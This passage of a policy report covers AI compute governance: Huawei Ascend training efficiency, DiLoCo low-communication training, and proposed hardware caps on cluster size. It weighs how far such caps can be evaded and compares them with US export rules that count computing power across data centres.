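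With publicly available settings, the chips reached only 11.7% of their peak speed. Communication took up 52% of the time they spent on tasks: 25% for tensor and data parallelism, 19% for pipeline transfers, and 8% for expert traffic. Much of the pipeline transfer time was spent waiting for other stages to finish. Expert traffic had been a problem for DeepSeek on H800s, and the team credits its low share here to the fast links.

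This communication was partly due to weak chips. Each had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers at first split layers across four chips to make the model fit, which added tensor-parallel traffic. Some of the computing was also slow because the code for the backward pass through V4's attention layers left the arithmetic circuits mostly idle while it moved data.

The team split the attention layers across two chips instead of four, rearranged the pipeline, moved some of the optimiser's records to ordinary server memory and rewrote the slowest code. Together these changes raised the figure to 34.2%. Fast links alone had not made training efficient, but software could reduce most of the remaining problems.

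The Shenzhen government has described a similar project on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. That cluster is small compared with the 16,000 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Huawei has since moved on to clusters of its newer Ascend 950 chips, which it said in April 2026 could run V4. On 2 December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training a model on these chips would be a larger test. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to use the 950 as the main training hardware for its next model. This is far from certain, because TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5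 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the claim to unnamed industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper.

A limit on the link speed of exported chips does not affect links that Huawei builds and installs in China. Controls on chipmaking can still hold Huawei back, because it needs about 230 Ascend 910Cs to match one 72-chip Nvidia rack. Any shortage of memory or processors therefore quickly reduces the number of large clusters it can build. BestHub reports that Huawei got most of its memory from Samsung in South Korea and had TSMC make most of its processors in Taiwan.

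### Low-communication training

In *DiLoCo* (2023), whose title is short for "distributed low-communication", Douillard and colleagues proposed a form of data parallelism that exchanges updates far less often than once per step. It works in rounds:

1. Several groups of chips, called workers, start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using a standard optimiser. These are the inner steps, and the workers exchange nothing during them.
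3. Each worker works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and the workers average these changes.
4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. This is the outer step, and every worker starts the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θᵢ for worker i's parameters at the end, and k for the number of workers, the average change is:

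Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θᵢ − θ)

Adding Δ to θ would average the copies. DiLoCo's outer step instead uses Nesterov momentum because this trained best in the original experiments. Nesterov momentum carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. *DiPaCo* (2024), which builds on the method, notes that researchers had used up to 64 workers and up to a thousand inner steps.

*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) explains that one DiLoCo exchange involves as much data as one ordinary gradient exchange, so DiLoCo reduces traffic only by exchanging less often. If workers exchange once every 500 training steps, traffic between them falls by 99.8%.

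Over 500 steps of the earlier Llama example, exchanging gradients on a 50 GB/s network adds 125 seconds to 650 seconds of computing. DiLoCo would exchange data only once in those 500 steps, for a quarter of a second, which cuts the overhead from 19% to 0.04%. Alternatively, a developer could accept the original 19% overhead and use links 500 times slower, at 0.1 GB/s per chip.

*Eager Updates* reduces the bandwidth requirement further by letting workers start the next round before the averaged update arrives. The exchange can then take as long as a full round. In this example, 0.02 GB/s per chip would be enough, or about 2.5 GB/s for a 128-chip copy of the model. The drawback is that each worker trains for a while without the others' latest contributions.

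DiLoCo could also make the model worse, since the copies drift apart between exchanges. The published results are encouraging at modest sizes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models trained with DiLoCo predicted web text as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism, with up to eight copies of the model and delays of several seconds per exchange. It reports that, as of November 2025, the largest models trained successfully with variants of the method had 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studies how the method behaves as models grow and reaches optimistic conclusions. But V4-Pro is 160 times as large as those 10-billion-parameter models, so their results are only indirect evidence about a model of its size.

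Model size also matters because DiLoCo only reduces traffic between workers, and the chips within each worker still need fast links if the model is too big for a single chip. By the memory estimate used earlier for Llama, a 10-billion-parameter model fits on three H100s, which can share a server. A model the size of V4-Pro would need about 400 H100s, so a developer training it with DiLoCo would still need several well-connected clusters of at least 400 chips each.

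## Limits on the size of the cluster

Even low-communication training needs groups of chips large enough to hold a copy of the model, so a government could limit the size of those groups. The 2022 US rule restricted the speed of each chip's links but let customers join as many chips as they could buy. A cap on cluster size would instead let chips exchange data at full speed but limit how many could be joined. With a cap of 256 chips, a university with 64 would be unaffected, while a developer with 16,000 would have to split them into at least 63 separate clusters.

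### The proposal of 2024

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose restricting chips so that they communicate freely with a pre-authorised number of other chips and very slowly with everything else. They reason that training a highly capable model takes thousands of chips working together, so a limit on connecting chips would also limit who can produce potentially dangerous models. Refusing to sell chips at all also blocks harmless uses, and a networking limit would block fewer of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise suggests that countries that cannot buy normal chips might be allowed to buy network-limited ones.

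A limit built into the hardware also stays in place when the chip moves or changes owner. It makes the forbidden use impossible or impractical, whereas an ordinary rule can only punish it afterwards. Sastry and colleagues want the limit not to affect consumers, and note that gamers gain nothing from linking large numbers of chips.

The proposal would do almost the opposite of the 2022 export test, which slowed the links inside the server but not the network between servers. A cluster cap would let NVLink run at full speed within a group of chips but make network connections out of the group very slow.

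Sastry and colleagues call this kind of enforcement "highly speculative". They say that nobody has proved it feasible or robust, and warn that adding such mechanisms to chips could create new security weaknesses. It would need ordinary enforcement alongside it. The authors disagree among themselves about which of the paper's proposals, if any, would be desirable. They also leave open how much bandwidth chips should have to the outside, which largely determines whether the idea would work.

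### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) and called it "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a more flexible design, the adjustable cap.

A fixed set is determined when the chips are assembled into one unit, and the customer cannot add to it. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The cap limits how many chips each chip may connect to, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change that number. A developer that met certain safety standards could get permission for a larger cluster, and the regulator could later withdraw that permission.

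Cluster management software could enforce the limit because it already has a record of how the machines are connected, but the owner runs it and might easily tamper with it. Switches and network adapters are harder to alter, but they have information only about the devices directly attached to them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send to other chips. Only chips with the right keys could read the data, so whoever issues the keys would control the size of the group.

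Encryption also has commercial value because it helps protect a valuable model from theft while it is running. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic on its connection to the rest of the server, and its NVLink ports would probably need similar ones. Encryption alone does not limit how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the outside, so the connection that takes in data and sends out results needs its own speed limit.

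Each chip would verify the arrangement with a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks whether anyone has changed the chip's firmware or connected extra chips. The chip would stop working if this component detected either change. A regulator would also want to verify remotely that a fixed set was still intact, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Routine repairs are another difficulty. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so a fixed set of chips that allows no replacements shrinks over time. If it does allow them, someone needs a secure way to approve each new chip, and an attacker could try to exploit the approval process.

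### How low would the outside limit have to be?

In 2023, BIS considered exempting a chip that could be connected in groups of up to 256 chips, with 1 GB/s of bandwidth to the outside. Suppose that this 1 GB/s applies to the whole group, in each direction, and that a developer wants to train Llama 3.1 405B on 18,432 H100s. The H100s would form 72 groups of 256, each holding two copies of the model.

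After each training step, the two copies in a group can add up their gradients at full speed. The group must then combine the result with those of the other 71 groups. At 2 bytes per parameter the gradients come to 810 GB, so by the earlier formula for a ring:

time = 2 × (71/72) × 810 GB ÷ 1 GB/s ≈ 1,600 seconds

The exchange takes 27 minutes, and the computing for each step takes 1.3 seconds, so a run that should take about 60 days would take almost 200 years. A single group working alone would finish in 12 years, so connecting the groups would make the run slower.

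Low-communication training changes this substantially. The table compares the length of the whole run when the groups exchange gradients after every step and when they exchange updates once every 500 steps, assuming that the chips never compute and communicate at the same time.

| Outside limit per group | One exchange | Run, exchanging every step | Run, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
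| 256 GB/s (1 GB/s per chip) | 6 seconds | 341 days | 60 days |
| 1 GB/s | 27 minutes | 198 years | 204 days |
| 0.1 GB/s | 4.4 hours | about 2,000 years | 4 years |
| 0.01 GB/s | 44 hours | about 20,000 years | 40 years |

A limit of 1 GB/s per chip, instead of per group, would hardly slow this developer. Even 1 GB/s per group may be too high. If the developer could send 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, each exchange would take 400 seconds and could happen entirely during the 11 minutes of computing between exchanges. The training run would then take about 60 days again. At 0.1 GB/s, with 4-bit numbers and the same overlap, it would take about a year.

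These figures probably overstate what the developer could achieve. Nobody has shown that a model of this size trains well across 72 groups with 500 steps between exchanges, let alone with 4-bit updates. A regulator would still be unwise to assume that the method will fail.

A low limit also hinders legitimate users, though less than one might expect. If each of the 256 chips generates about 2,000 tokens per second, close to what Huawei's system achieved with DeepSeek-R1, the whole group sends out only 0.002 GB/s of text, at roughly 4 bytes per token. But loading the 810 GB of Llama parameters would take 14 minutes at 1 GB/s, over two hours at 0.1 GB/s and most of a day at 0.01 GB/s. The limit would be harder on users who work with video or large scientific datasets. For groups of this size, a limit near 0.1 GB/s looks more sensible than 1 GB/s.

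By the memory estimate used earlier, a group of 256 H100s can hold a model of about one trillion parameters during training. A developer training a larger model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would have to split each copy of it across groups. Intermediate results would then cross the slow links between groups in every step, even with low-communication training.

But a single group of 256 H800s could train DeepSeek-V3 in about 15 months if it worked as efficiently as the original cluster. No limit on bandwidth between the group and other chips, however low, would prevent this.

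### Objections and replies

O'Gara and colleagues accept that better low-communication training would weaken limits on cluster size more than it would weaken most other hardware controls. Lowering the outside limit helps, as the example shows, but only up to a point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing fixed sets alongside offline licensing, in which a chip stops working after a set amount of computation unless its owner obtains a new licence. Training over slow links does not get around licensing, because the licence counts the work done by each chip. Licensing is also far more intrusive than a networking limit.

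Chips keep getting more powerful, so a cap on the number of chips allows more computing power over time. A group of 256 B200s does as much arithmetic as about 590 H100s. Regulators could avoid this by stating the cap in TPP, but that would not account for better training methods, which let developers do more with the same hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small" and overlap with consumer chips. A fixed set would keep its original size, but a regulator could lower an adjustable cap if it had a secure way to change limits on chips already in use. O'Gara and colleagues are not sure that such a way exists.

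Some legitimate work needs thousands of connected chips, including large scientific simulations and the training of models that pose no particular danger. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that limits could affect such work by accident. An adjustable cap would let a regulator approve it case by case, but the regulator would then decide who may do large-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing power can concentrate power in this way. A government could reduce the problem by requiring the limit only on chips exported to certain countries.

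The limit would also come too late for the chips already in data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace existing hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), RAND found that the H100 already has counters for the data that crosses its NVLink and server connections. In the meantime, regulators could use these counters to check how chips are being used, although enforcing a maximum would take additional logic. Owners would have little reason to accept an update that restricts hardware they have paid for, and Huawei would have no reason to build the limit into its chips.

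Tampering may be the hardest problem. Groups of chips need to exchange only their combined updates, so an attacker might be able to link them by compromising a few devices, whereas defeating many other controls would require compromising every chip. Chips also have more than one kind of connection, and a limit on NVLink alone would leave the others unrestricted. The usual proposed defenses are tamper-resistant casings, chips that disable themselves, and inspections. These would make cheating harder, but a government with a large budget and physical possession of the chips would be hard to stop.

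### Limits in law that count computing power

US export rules already limit how much computing power someone can bring together, without requiring special hardware. The first of these rules, from October 2022, requires a licence for chips and other items that the exporter knows are for a supercomputer in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 80 feet square and 6.5 feet high.

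By Nvidia's published specifications, about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold. But 64-bit speed is a poor measure for AI because developers train mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Nvidia cut the 64-bit speed of the H800 and H20 to almost nothing, with little effect on AI work. As a result, only the 32-bit threshold applies to those chips in practice.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued that Chinese AI clusters breached this control. That is plausible for large clusters of H20s, since about 4,500 of them reach the limit of 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision. Other cases depend on which operations are counted. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is under the limit, but about 1,000 if the count includes a faster mode that takes 32-bit numbers and multiplies them less precisely. The definition also depends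 on physical space, so a company could spread the same chips over a larger area and connect them with longer cables.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted computing power by country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule gave countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, whether or not anyone connected them. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026.

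The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed it, comes closer to capping cluster size. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

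This closed a large gap. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import.

The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs, but it still allows substantial ones. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. If they matched the H800s DeepSeek used, they could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months.

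The new rule also counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose connections let them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. This description doesn't depend on distance or floor space, and it includes no minimum link speed. An operator therefore could not avoid the threshold just by dividing its chips between several connected buildings, even if the customer used low-communication training. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents from several unrelated companies, stays below the threshold at each, and connects the groups itself. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the rule adds up computing power by the deadline of 19 January 2027.

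Unlike a fixed set, the rule can apply to chips already installed. Data centres that were serving these customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. Nothing in the chips will stop an operator that ignores the deadline, so BIS has to find out who is using the chips and how many are working together.
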